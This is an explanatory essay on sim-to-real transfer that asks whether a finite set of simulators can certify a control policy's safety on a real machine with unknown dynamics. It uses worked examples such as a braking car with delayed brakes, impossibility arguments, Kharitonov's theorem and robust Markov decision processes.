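# Can a finite set of simulators guarantee safety in a real environment whose dynamics are unknown?

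## The question and the terms it needs

Sim-to-real transfer means training or testing a controller in a computer simulation and then using it on a physical machine. Engineers do this with walking robots, drones, robot arms and cars. Many of the controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing the next action, possibly based on everything the machine has observed so far.

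Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, define a simulator as software that implements the dynamics of an environment and in which actions have no real consequences. The dynamics are the rule by which the environment moves from one state to the next after an action. The lack of consequences is much of the appeal. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, point out that a learner must visit harmful states to learn to avoid them, and in a simulator those visits hurt nobody. Simulated experience is also far cheaper and faster than real experience. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that training a four-legged robot to walk takes minutes on simulators that run on graphics processors.

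According to the same monograph, policies for legged robots trained only in simulation now routinely work on real robots without further training, but robots that handle objects still typically need some real data. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) credits simulation with a key role in drone controllers that beat human champions at racing.

Success in simulation alone is weak evidence of safety in the real environment, because every simulator approximates physics. It may assume that links never bend, motors respond instantly, and battery voltage never sags under load. Its values for friction or mass may be wrong, and real parts wear. Training makes the problem worse because it searches for whatever behaviour earns reward, which can include behaviour that works only because of an error in the simulator.

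*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, trained across many randomly varied simulators. The policies kept to their safety limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the hardware, over five trials with the car and ten with the robot.

### A car and a barrier

In an invented example, a car travels towards a barrier at 10 m/s, and its policy is to brake fully when the barrier is 11 m away. A car braking from speed v stops after v²/(2μg) metres, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The designer has three simulators that differ only in μ.

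| Dynamics | Friction | Brake delay | Stopping distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator 1 | 0.5 | none | 10.2 m | stops in time |
| Simulator 2 | 0.7 | none | 7.3 m | stops in time |
| Simulator 3 | 0.9 | none | 5.7 m | stops in time |
| Reality | 0.6 | 0.3 s | 8.5 + 3 = 11.5 m | hits the barrier |

The real friction is well within the range that the designer tested. The car crashes because its brakes act 0.3 s late, and in that time it travels another 3 m at full speed. A fourth simulator with exactly the right friction would not have helped, because it would have predicted 8.5 m and been wrong by 3 m. Simulator 1, which has the wrong friction, is wrong by only 1.3 m.

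The delay is an unmodelled effect, meaning a part of the real dynamics that no simulator reproduces under any setting of its parameters. A simulator with friction 0.44 would give the same 11.5 m, but only by coincidence. From 5 m/s, it would stop the car in 2.9 m, while the real car would need 3.6 m.

Simulators often leave out the delay between measurement and action. Lee (2026) explains in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that in many simulators the physics advances only after the policy has returned an action, so no simulated time passes while the policy computes. A real robot keeps moving during sensing, computation and communication, so the command it receives is based on an old measurement. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) notes that moving parts add further delays, which most simulators also leave out.

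### Cost, budget and the formal question

The standard model for problems of this kind is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (here the car's position and speed), a set of actions (how hard to brake), the dynamics p, a reward to maximise and a cost to keep within a budget. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. The cost measures harm, and it accumulates over a run. For a policy π under dynamics p, the expected cost is

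C(π, p) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

where cₜ is the cost at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. A policy is safe if its expected cost is at most the budget d.

For the car, let the cost be the number of metres it covers after the command to brake, and let the budget be 11 metres. The run is short, so every metre can count in full. The policy's cost is then 10.2, 7.3 and 5.7 in the simulators and 11.5 in reality.

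"Safe" here describes an average. If the stopping distance varied from run to run between 9 and 12 m, with a mean of 10.5, the policy would count as safe even though it would sometimes hit the barrier. A designer who objects can set the cost at 1 for a run with a collision and 0 for any other. The budget is then the highest probability of collision that the designer will tolerate.

The task is to find a policy π with C(π, p⋆) ≤ d, and among such policies one with a high reward, when the real dynamics p⋆ are unknown. The designer can compute only the costs in n simulators, C(π, p₁), …, C(π, pₙ). The question is therefore whether n inequalities about the simulators ever imply one about reality. There is a proof that they do not without some further premise. Any premise that ties p⋆ to the simulators is a linking assumption, such as "one of the simulators is close to reality". *Safe Learning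 in Robotics* (2021), a review of the field, makes the general point that the ability to guarantee safe control depends on how much the designer knows beforehand and on what kind of uncertainty remains.

The mismatch is called the sim-to-real gap, a term that covers two different quantities. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between the simulated and real environments the "reality gap", and the difference between one policy's results in the two the "performance gap". A large reality gap can be harmless if the policy never depends on the part that is wrong. A small one can be serious, as in the car example, where everything is right except for 0.3 s and the car crashes. A single figure for the gap also doesn't show where a model is wrong. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) therefore computes a separate bound for each state and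 action on how far a simulator departs from a mathematical model of the system, and each bound holds with a stated confidence.

### Families of simulators

A simulator family is the set of simulators that a designer uses for training or testing, each with its own dynamics. The members usually share one program and differ in parameters such as friction, mass, motor strength and sensor noise. The literature writes the list of parameters as ξ. A family's width is the range of conditions it spans, and its density is how closely the members are spaced within that range. The car's family spans friction values from 0.5 to 0.9, with members 0.2 apart.

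Extra density would add nothing there, because stopping distance falls steadily as friction rises, and a policy that is safe at 0.5 is safe at every higher value. In systems where safety can change sharply between two tested settings, a sparse family may miss the unsafe values. Extra width would have helped the car's designer, because the car would have crashed in any simulator with friction below about 0.46. That crash would have shown that the plan left too little margin, even though the real road is much less slippery.

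Domain randomization is the usual way to train on a family of simulators. As Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) describe it in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, the designer defines the family by physical factors, and the program picks one simulator at random at the start of each training episode. The formulation by As and colleagues adds a safety constraint, so the aim is to maximise the average reward over the family while keeping the average cost within d.

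An average constraint is weaker than a constraint in every simulator. Suppose the car's designer adds a simulator with friction 0.4, in which the car needs 12.7 m and crashes. The mean cost over the four simulators is 9.0 m, so the policy still satisfies the average constraint. "Safe in simulation" can therefore mean safe on average or safe in every simulator. The second meaning, C(π, pᵢ) ≤ d for every i, is stronger and is the natural starting point for a guarantee.

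Policies with memory gain the most from a family of simulators. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) let the policy depend on the whole history of a run, so that it can infer which dynamics it is facing and adjust. A car with such a policy might tap the brakes early in a drive to test how slippery the road is.

Designers can also allow for the gap by lowering the budget in simulation by a margin m, so that the requirement becomes C(π, pᵢ) ≤ d − m. For the car, any margin above 0.8 m would have ruled out the plan, since stopping in Simulator 1 takes 10.2 m of the 11 m. Such measures lead to conservatism, which is the performance a policy gives up because it must be safe under conditions that do not hold in reality. If the family included a road with friction 0.3, the car would have to brake 17 m before the barrier, although 11.5 m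 is enough on the real road.

*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a wider training distribution covers larger errors in the model but makes learning harder and may make the policy more cautious. However, widening the distribution need not consistently improve or worsen performance. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid's error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.345 m/s after training on a narrow range, 0.265 m/s after training on a wide one, and 0.201 m/s after training on the reference range that the researchers chose.

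### What "unknown" allows

"Unknown" dynamics may mean only that nobody can write down p⋆, in which case data from the real system can still be used. Fickinger and colleagues fit the distribution of simulator parameters to a fixed set of recordings from the real system before any training. Tangri and Calliess also use recordings, taken from a controller that is already running safely in the real environment.

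On the stricter reading, the designer has no data from the real environment. A guarantee is zero-shot if the designer obtains it before either the designer or the policy has used any such data. Work by As and colleagues seeks a zero-shot guarantee, and Chen and colleagues also learn the policy from simulators alone.

In the toy case, the real car would need 3.6 m to stop from 5 m/s on an empty stretch of the same road, but even the simulator with the most slippery road predicts only 2.5 m. One harmless test would therefore show that none of the three simulators matches the real car, which no amount of further simulation with them could show.

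*Physical AI* observes that "zero-shot" usually means only that nobody fine-tuned the policy on the target robot. Developers may still have used real data to set the simulator's parameters, reconstruct the scene or choose which version of the policy to use. A successful zero-shot transfer in this sense is therefore weak evidence about what simulation can do without real data.

### Certain, probable, and probable on average

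Guarantees differ in both their assumptions and their conclusions. A guarantee is certain if C(π, p⋆) ≤ d holds whenever p⋆ belongs to a stated set, with no exception for unlucky samples. One example is "If friction is at least 0.5 and the brakes act at once, the car stops within 10.2 m." The mathematics is correct, but the car still crashes because the assumption about the brakes is false.

A guarantee for this particular environment can also be probabilistic. Here p⋆ is fixed, and the randomness comes from the data the designer collects from it. Tangri and Calliess use such data to compute an upper bound on a new policy's cost in the real environment, and they deploy the policy only if the bound is within budget. Their guarantee limits the probability that they ever deploy an unsafe policy, however many updates they make. A poor simulator does not weaken this guarantee, but it increases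 the amount of real data needed to pass the test.

The remaining kind of guarantee is probabilistic and covers a population of environments. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) uses a dataset of example environments to derive an upper bound on a policy's expected cost in new ones. *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (2021) assumes that N training environments are drawn independently from a distribution D. With probability at least 1 − δ over that draw, the policy's average cost over D is no higher than a bound that the designer can compute. If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the average cost is the probability of failure in a new environment drawn from D.

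When such a promise concerns failures, it has a risk level and a confidence level. The risk level is the share of environments in which the policy may fail, and the confidence level is the probability that the stated bound on that share is correct. With a risk level of 5% and a confidence level of 99%, a manufacturer can be fairly sure that at most one car in twenty will hit its barrier. That may be useful to an insurer, but it gives almost no assurance to the owner of the car with late brakes, since that car may be one of the failures the guarantee permits.

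### Five views

Researchers disagree about which assumption linking the simulators to the real system is reasonable, and there are five main views. The most sceptical is that simulation alone cannot guarantee safety, because the same simulator results are compatible with both safe and unsafe real dynamics. The second is that a well-built family of models contains the real system, as Chen and colleagues assume of their simulator's set of models. The third requires only that some simulator be close to the real system, which limits how far the real system can exceed its safety limit. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) bounds this excess by a constant times the distance between the estimated and true parameters. The fourth, common among statisticians, treats the real system as one more draw from the distribution that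 produced the training environments, as *PAC-Bayes Control* does. The fifth, which Tangri and Calliess put into practice, is that the guarantee has to come from real measurements and that good simulators reduce how many are needed.

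## The view that simulation alone certifies nothing

A simulator computes its results from its own dynamics, not the real ones. The car's designer would get the same three stopping distances whether the real brakes act at once, act late or fail. The sceptic therefore argues that no zero-shot guarantee exists without a linking assumption. In the four steps of the argument, P is the set of all dynamics that the designer has not ruled out.

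1. To certify a policy π is to assert that C(π, p⋆) ≤ d. If the designer knows only that p⋆ belongs to P, the assertion is justified only when C(π, p) ≤ d for every p in P.
2. Simulator results remove nothing from P, because they would have been the same whichever member of P was real.
3. If π breaks the budget under even one member of P, no number of simulator results can certify π.
4. Without a linking assumption, P contains every conceivable dynamics, so the designer can certify only a policy that is safe under all of them.

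Such policies hardly ever exist. Suppose that one state of the environment incurs a cost of 1 per step whatever the machine does, as a wreck might. One conceivable rule sends the machine into that state after its first action and keeps it there. The discounted cost from then on is γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ = 0.9. If the budget is below 9, every policy fails under this rule, however careful it is. Even leaving the car parked fails, since a parked car could conceivably roll into the barrier.

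Accepting a probabilistic guarantee does not help. A procedure that uses only simulator results, even a randomized one, has the same chance of certifying π whatever the real dynamics are. If some possible dynamics make π unsafe, and the procedure may wrongly certify π at most 1% of the time under any dynamics, then it can certify π at most 1% of the time even when π is safe.

Researchers who prove safety theorems accept this reasoning. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) study machines that keep learning in the real environment and must satisfy a safety constraint from the first run. They call safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed", because nobody can certify a policy without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. They assume that the real dynamics differ from a prior model, which may be a simulator, by no more than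 a known number B. They also assume that at least one policy satisfies the constraint with a margin under all the dynamics that B allows. Both assumptions are necessary, because B may be too small to include the real dynamics or so large that no policy passes.

### Infinitely many simulators

The argument holds for any number of simulators, even infinitely many. Suppose the car's designer has a simulator for every friction value from 0.44 to 1, all with brakes that act at once. The car approaches at 5 m/s and brakes 3 m before the barrier. It stops within 2.9 m in every simulator, including the one with the right friction, but the real car needs 3.6 m and hits the barrier.

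If the family of simulators contained every conceivable rule, the designer would need no linking assumption, but no policy would pass. If some policy does pass, the family must leave out some rules under which that policy is unsafe, and the designer needs a reason to believe that the real system does not follow one of them. In *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022), the learner may run every simulator in the set any number of times, yet the analysis still assumes that the set contains the real environment, "to make the problem tractable".

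Given a limit on the gap, a finite number of simulators can be enough. Vignola and colleagues draw M simulators at random from a statistical model of the possible dynamics. They calculate how large M must be for at least one to lie within a distance ζ of the real dynamics, with probability 1 − δ. When a close draw is rare, their formula comes to about

M ≈ ln(1/δ) · exp(k(B²/2 + φ(ζ))),

where k is the number of state variables and φ(ζ) rises as ζ shrinks. With four state variables, doubling B from 1 to 2 multiplies M by about 400. The researchers call the count conservative and find that far fewer simulators work in practice. M is finite for any B, but a designer with no value for B cannot calculate it at all.

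### A small gap that breaks the budget

Assuming that the simulators are close to reality is not enough to guarantee safety. In an example that As and colleagues construct, every simulator is as close as one likes and the policy is still unsafe.

The environment has three states. From the start, s₀, each of two actions leads in one step to s₁ or s₂, where the machine stays forever. Each step in s₁ brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other states bring neither. With γ = 0.9, a machine that lands in s₁ accumulates a cost of 9, so the expected cost of an action is 9 times its chance of leading to s₁. The largest permitted distance between a simulator and reality, ε, is 0.05. The cost budget is 9 × (0.5 + ε) = 4.95.

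| Action | Chance of s₁ in every simulator | Simulated cost | Real chance of s₁ | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.55 | 4.95 | 0.60 | 5.40 |
| a₂ | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.55 | 4.95 |

As and colleagues measure distance by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution of next states into the other. Here a probability of 0.05 moves one unit, from s₂ to s₁, so every simulator is exactly ε from reality.

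Domain randomization selects a₁, which has a higher reward than a₂ and a simulated cost of 4.95, exactly the budget. In the real environment, the cost of a₁ is 5.4, which is 9% over budget. Choosing a₁ even occasionally would exceed the budget, so the only safe policy is to always choose a₂.

All the simulators in the example have the same dynamics, so it makes no difference how often training uses each one. A designer who required safety in every simulator, instead of on average, would still accept a₁, even after adding a million more simulators of the same kind.

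Close simulators can still support a guarantee if the designer knows how close they are and sets a margin to match. The policy in the example exactly meets the budget in simulation, so any margin would exclude it. It exceeds the budget in the real environment by 9ε, which shrinks as the simulators improve (the factor of 9 reflects the effective length of the run). A designer who knew that ε was 0.05 could lower the simulated budget by 0.45, to 4.5. Action a₁ would then fail and a₂ would pass, as they should.

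That knowledge has to come from outside the simulators. As and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the distance would require data from the real system, and their algorithm uses disagreement among simulators as a substitute.

### Real environments that one simulator cannot separate

Other impossibility results use pairs of real environments. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) consider runs of H steps, where the simulated and real probabilities of any event differ by at most ε at each step. They construct one simulator and two possible real environments that are both within ε of it but require different policies.

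The designer takes the best policy from the simulator, runs it in the real environment with some random actions mixed in, and uses the data to choose a final policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that in at least one of the two environments, the final policy earns on average at least ε/32 less than the best possible reward, unless the number of real runs grows exponentially with H, roughly doubling with each extra step in the task.

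In another of their constructions, the designer collects real data with a policy that explores the simulator thoroughly, but no amount of this data is enough to distinguish the two environments. Any final policy therefore falls short by at least ε in one of them. These theorems concern lost reward, so they do not directly show that a policy breaks a safety budget. But they extend the sceptic's point to a designer who has real data and used only the simulator to decide how to collect it.

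A simulator that cannot certify a policy may still be very useful. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to push a puck with a robot arm, and it failed in all six real trials. They then used the simulator to train exploration policies, and the robot learned from the real data these policies collected to succeed in all six trials. They also cite 2021 lower bounds by Malik and others, which show that efficient transfer is impossible in general, although those bounds do not cover the class of environments Wagenmaker and colleagues study.

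A family of simulators may not be enough for good performance even if it contains the real environment. Chen and colleagues show that the policy from domain randomization can lose reward in proportion to the length of the run. This can happen when the family is large and its members do not vary smoothly, even if each has a simple mathematical structure.

### The dispute over small structural errors

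Philosophers of science have debated a similar question about weather and climate models. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) distinguish uncertain parameters from structural model error, in which the model's equations differ from those of the real system. Leaving out the delay in the car's brakes is a structural error.

Frigg and colleagues use the example of fish in a pond. A modeller predicts next week's population with the formula 4r(1 − r), where r is this week's population as a fraction of the maximum. The true formula is slightly different, but the two formulas' one-week forecasts never differ by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues started both formulas from the same cluster of 1,024 nearby populations. The two sets of predictions still overlapped fairly well after four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. They repeated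 this with 2,048 different starting clusters, and the model's probabilities after eight weeks agreed with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases.

The four-week forecasts were also worse than they looked. Frigg and colleagues simulated casinos that used these forecasts to set odds and took bets from gamblers who had no extra information. Each casino began with £1,000,000. Most went bankrupt after a few rounds, and the last closed after 40 rounds.

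Frigg and colleagues use Erica Thompson's term "hawkmoth effect", coined by analogy with the butterfly effect, for the loss of predictive value caused by a small error in a model's structure. They argue that it is probably common in nonlinear models, and that anyone who uses such a model for prediction should have to show that small changes to its equations have only small effects. They concede that they know of no rigorous proof of the general claim. Thompson and Smith argue in *Escape from model land* that decisions are more robust when they rest on the best estimates of real quantities than on quantities that are optimal only within an imperfect model.

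Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) criticised this line of argument in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, and Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) developed a mathematical reply in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*. Frigg and colleagues had appealed to structural stability, the property that trajectories change only a little when the equations change a little. Nabergall and colleagues point out that a single badly behaved model nearby is enough to destroy this property, even if nearly all the other nearby models give excellent predictions. They say that the solar system lacks structural stability, yet astronomers predict it very well.

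They also reject the measure of closeness used in the fish example. They prove that adding a small enough multiple of any bounded function to a model of this type keeps its one-step error below any chosen level. Models that are close in this sense can therefore do almost anything in the long run, so the divergence in the example is unsurprising.

Nabergall and colleagues agree that small structural changes sometimes matter a great deal. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached land, one leading weather model predicted that it would hit New York and another that it would head out to sea. They conclude that modellers have to examine the evidence case by case. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, argue that these criticisms fail.

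Nabergall and colleagues have the stronger position on how common the effect is, since one contrived pond is weak evidence about typical models. But a safety guarantee has to hold for every system its assumptions allow, so one neighbouring system that behaves badly is enough to break it. Their theorem even supports the sceptic, because a designer who knows only that the one-step error is small cannot rule out a neighbouring system that behaves very differently over a long run.

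Control has an advantage over forecasting because a controller can measure the state at every step and correct small errors before they grow, whereas the fish forecast ran for eight weeks without new data. But feedback cannot keep the car safe, because by the time the controller can detect the delay, the brakes are already fully on and it has no stronger action left.

### How much physics rules out

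Engineers can reply that they never claimed a guarantee without assumptions. They assume, for example, that a car cannot jump instantly to the barrier. The laws of motion exclude nearly everything in the sceptic's set P, and what remains may be small enough for a sensible policy to pass.

This is a good answer to the claim that certification is hopeless, but it does not cover the delayed brakes in the example. The car obeys Newton's laws, and at 10 m/s a delay of τ seconds adds 10τ metres to its stopping distance. With the real friction of 0.6, the car stops within 11 m only if the delay is at most 0.25 s, and with a friction of 0.5 the limit is 0.08 s. No law of mechanics keeps the delay below either limit, because it depends on the hydraulics, electronics and software of this particular car.

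A designer who has thought of the delay can allow for it. A bench test might show that the brakes always act within 0.3 s. If friction is also at least 0.5, braking 13.2 m before the barrier is safe, and the designer can prove this before the car drives on the real road. The proof still depends on a measurement of real brakes, which no simulator could have supplied.

In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) build a similar allowance into a system that lets a robot learn while a backup controller protects it. The backup takes over before the robot reaches the edge of the safe region, which leaves room for delays. The designer has to know roughly how long these delays are to decide how early the backup should take over.

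Effects that nobody has thought of are harder to handle. Mao and colleagues separate known physics and noise of unknown size from "unknown unknowns", such as freezing rain, which are difficult to simulate and often leave too little data to model. They observe that an earlier method with a proof of safety assumes the sim-to-real gap and the unknown unknowns are manageable. They add that physics-based backup controllers have a similar weakness, because they are usually assumed to be safe, which is doubtful when their model is badly wrong.

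The designer might instead make a general allowance for whatever the simulators have missed, say 40% on top of the simulated stopping distance. This would be enough at 10 m/s, where the real car needs 35% more distance than a simulator with the right friction predicts. But the car needs 70% more at 5 m/s, and nearly three times the predicted distance at 2 m/s. The delay adds a distance proportional to speed, while the braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a fixed percentage that is enough at high speed is too small at low speed.

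## The view that the family contains the real system

The sceptic's argument fails if the designer can limit the set of possible dynamics. Call the limited set U. A policy π that keeps to its budget under every member of U also keeps to it in reality, provided that the real dynamics belong to U:

if p⋆ ∈ U, and C(π, p) ≤ d for every p in U, then C(π, p⋆) ≤ d.

The guarantee is certain, and its proof takes one step because p⋆ is one of the dynamics the condition covers. In *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) described the same approach to optimisation with inexact data. The data are known only to belong to an "uncertainty set" U, and the constraints must hold for every value in U.

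In the simplest version, the family U is the list of simulators, so the friction of the real road would have to be exactly 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. This is hard to believe of a physical machine. The real system more plausibly lies in a range that the simulators bound, such as all friction values from 0.5 to 0.9. But the designer can then simulate only a few of the infinitely many systems in that range, and needs a theorem to cover the rest.

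### Checking a list

With n simulators and a fixed policy, the check takes n evaluations, and the policy passes if the highest of the n costs is within the budget. The designer can calculate each cost exactly if the simulator has finitely many states and known transition probabilities. Let V(s) be the expected cost from state s onwards and P(s′|s) the probability that the policy leads from s to s′. Then

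V(s) = c(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′),

which gives one linear equation per state.

If a simulator only produces sample runs, the designer has to estimate the cost by averaging over them. Suppose the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the designer runs the policy 10,000 times in each of three simulators. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), the designer can be 99.9% confident that none of the three collision probabilities exceeds its observed rate by more than 0.02. Four times as many runs would halve that margin. This error concerns only what happens in the simulators, so enough computing time can make it negligible.

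### When a few extremes cover a whole range

The braking car needs the most distance on the most slippery road. It needs 12.7 m at friction 0.4 and no more than that at any friction value up to 0.9, so a car that brakes 13 m before the barrier is safe across the whole range. The designer has to know from the physics that stopping distance falls as friction rises, because a single simulation can't show it.

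The car with late brakes would also have stopped in time under this plan, since it needs only 11.5 m. But the theorem doesn't cover it, because its brakes don't act at once. On a road with friction 0.5, which is also within the range, the same car would need 13.2 m and hit the barrier.

Few systems have such an obvious worst member. Control theorists have studied the problem most fully for stability, the property that any disturbance eventually dies away. In a linear system, each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of all the variables. The system is stable if every root of its characteristic polynomial, a₀ + a₁s + a₂s² + …, has a negative real part.

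Suppose the designer knows only that each coefficient lies between a low value and a high one. For a polynomial of degree 10, there are 2,048 ways to set every coefficient to one of its two extremes, and infinitely many polynomials in between. Vladimir Kharitonov proved in 1978 that four polynomials settle the matter, whatever the degree. If these four are stable, so is every member of the family (as long as the range of the leading coefficient excludes zero):

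| Polynomial | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Later coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | low | low | high | high | repeat the pattern |
| Second | high | high | low | low | repeat the pattern |
| Third | low | high | high | low | repeat the pattern |
| Fourth | high | low | low | high | repeat the pattern |

The cubic case shows why checking only the extremes can be enough. A cubic with positive coefficients is stable exactly when a₁a₂ > a₀a₃. The member most likely to fail has the smallest a₁ and a₂ and the largest a₀ and a₃. This is the fourth polynomial in the table. Suppose a₀ ranges from 1 to 5, a₁ from 3 to 4 and a₂ from 2 to 3, with a₃ fixed at 1. The condition for that member is 3 × 2 > 5 × 1, which holds, so every cubic in the family is stable. If a₀ could reach 7, some of the cubics would be unstable.

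The theorem treats the coefficients as independent. In a real machine, one mass may affect several of them, so the family includes combinations that no real machine could have. A pass is still valid, but a safe machine may fail because of an impossible combination. Stability also does not guarantee safety, since a car with stable steering can swing into the next lane before it settles.

A shared Lyapunov function can limit such swings. A Lyapunov function V measures how far a system is from rest and falls along every path the system can take, much as friction drains the energy of a pendulum. Suppose the state x changes at the rate Ax, and the uncertain parameters enter the matrix A linearly. Every possible A is then a weighted average of a few extreme matrices A₁, …, Aₙ. The designer looks for a function of the form V(x) = xᵀQx, where Q is a matrix that makes V positive everywhere except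 at rest. Under A, the rate of change of V is

xᵀ(AᵀQ + QA)x.

This expression is linear in A. If it is negative for each extreme matrix, it is negative for every weighted average of them, because an average of negative numbers is negative. So n tests are enough to certify all of these matrices, provided that the same Q passes every test.

The argument still works if the parameters change during the run, since V does not depend on them. It also shows that if the machine starts where V is at most 1, it stays there, and the designer can check that this region contains no obstacle.

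### Systems that lie between safe simulators

Without a shared Lyapunov function, a system between two stable simulators can be unstable. Take two simulators of a system with two variables, x and y, and these matrices:

A₁ = [[−1, 4], [0, −1]] and A₂ = [[−1, 0], [4, −1]].

In the first simulator, both variables decay, but y also pushes x up. If both start at 1, x rises to about 1.9 before decaying toward zero. In the second, x pushes y up instead. Both eigenvalues of each matrix are −1, so both simulators are stable.

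Suppose the real system is the average of the two, [[−1, 2], [2, −1]]. Its eigenvalues are 1 and −3, and the positive one makes it unstable. If both variables start at 1, they are about 150 times as large after five units of time. Each simulator contains only half of a feedback loop, and the instability requires both halves.

The system is unstable at most mixtures of A₁ and A₂, including the midpoint. If the real matrix gives weight w to A₁ and 1 − w to A₂, its eigenvalues are −1 ± 4√(w(1 − w)), so the system is unstable for every w between about 0.07 and 0.93. A third simulator almost anywhere between the first two would have revealed the problem, so the density of simulators matters here in a way that it does not for the braking car.

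Kharitonov's theorem would also have revealed the instability, but only with the right coefficient ranges. The polynomial for this system is s² + 2s + 1 − 16w(1 − w). Its constant term is 1 in both simulators and −3 halfway between them, so a designer who took the range from the two simulators alone would have missed the values that make the system unstable.

Averaging can also create danger when transitions are random. For example, a delivery robot may drift onto a steep ramp, state B. In Simulator 1, the steering is poor, so the robot always reaches B, but the tyres grip and it is unharmed. In Simulator 2, the tyres always slip on the ramp, but the steering is perfect, so the robot never goes there.

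| Dynamics | Chance of reaching B | Chance of harm at B | Overall chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Simulator 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Half-and-half mixture | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Worst simulator for each state | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the mixture, the robot drifts onto the ramp in half of the runs and slips in half of those. Tossing a coin to choose one simulator for the whole run would never cause harm, but the mixture averages the dynamics separately at each state, so it behaves as a real robot with mediocre steering and mediocre tyres might. An exercise in Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), makes the general point that the worst dynamics can lie inside the uncertainty set and not at its extremes.

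### A worst case for each state

The last row of the table comes from the standard method for such problems, the robust Markov decision process. Its main sources are *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002; journal version 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). For each state s and action a, the designer specifies a set P(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state. An imaginary adversary then sees the policy and picks the most harmful distribution from each set.

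Iyengar works with rewards. In terms of cost, the lowest worst-case cost from each state satisfies

V(s) = minₐ max over p in P(s, a) of [c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′)].

To check a given policy, the designer replaces the minimum with the policy's own action. A computer starts with any guess for V and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

The equation relies on rectangularity, which Iyengar describes as "a sort of independence assumption". The adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in any other. In the robot example, the adversary can take the steering from Simulator 1 and the tyres from Simulator 2.

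Rectangularity makes the calculation fast. With three simulators and 20 states, choosing one simulator's dynamics for each state gives about 3.5 billion possible hybrids. The recursion covers all of them by repeatedly comparing three options in each state. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, likewise found that robustness adds practically no computation for the sets they studied.

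The recursion also covers mixtures, because the expression in brackets is linear in p, so a weighted average of the simulators' distributions can't give a higher value than the worst of them. A policy that passes is therefore safe in every simulator, every hybrid and every mixture. The recursion would have revealed the danger on the ramp to the robot's designer using only the two simulators that showed no harm.

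Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément shows this with a machine that moves around a map and earns a reward each time it is at home. The adversary chooses the probabilities of moving along each road, subject to a rule that balances the traffic into and out of each place. To minimize the reward, the adversary tries to make the machine visit every other place before it returns. Calculating the worst case would therefore reveal whether the map has a round trip that visits each place exactly once. Deciding this is NP-hard, and no efficient general method is known.

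The faster calculation is conservative. If the harm budget were 30%, the robot's policy would be safe under every mixture of its two simulators, since none gives more than a 25% chance of harm. The rectangular check would still reject the policy because one hybrid gives a 100% chance. Grand-Clément proves that the recursion gives the exact optimum for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor only if the set of all mixtures is rectangular. Using a different kind of set helps only to a limited extent. In *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2024) reports that non-rectangular sets that suit this kind of recursion have rectangular equivalents.

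Whether 100% is too pessimistic depends on whether the real dynamics can change during a run. Grand-Clément shows that an adversary who chooses the dynamics afresh at every step produces the same worst case as the rectangular set. If the robot's steering and grip vary from minute to minute, the steering can fail at the junction and the tyres can slip on the ramp in the same run, so 100% is right. If both are fixed when the robot leaves the factory, 100% may be far too high. Iyengar concedes that an adversary who can change the dynamics at every step is "not always appropriate".

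For the braking car, rectangularity does not make the check too cautious. The lowest friction is the worst at every position and speed, so the adversary picks the same simulator in every state, and the worst hybrid is that simulator. The check becomes too cautious only when different simulators are worst in different states.

### Finding a policy that passes

So far the policy has been given, but a designer usually has to find one and also wants it to perform well. In a robust constrained Markov decision process, the aim is to find the policy with the best worst-case performance among those whose worst-case cost stays within budget. The worst simulator for performance may not be the worst for safety.

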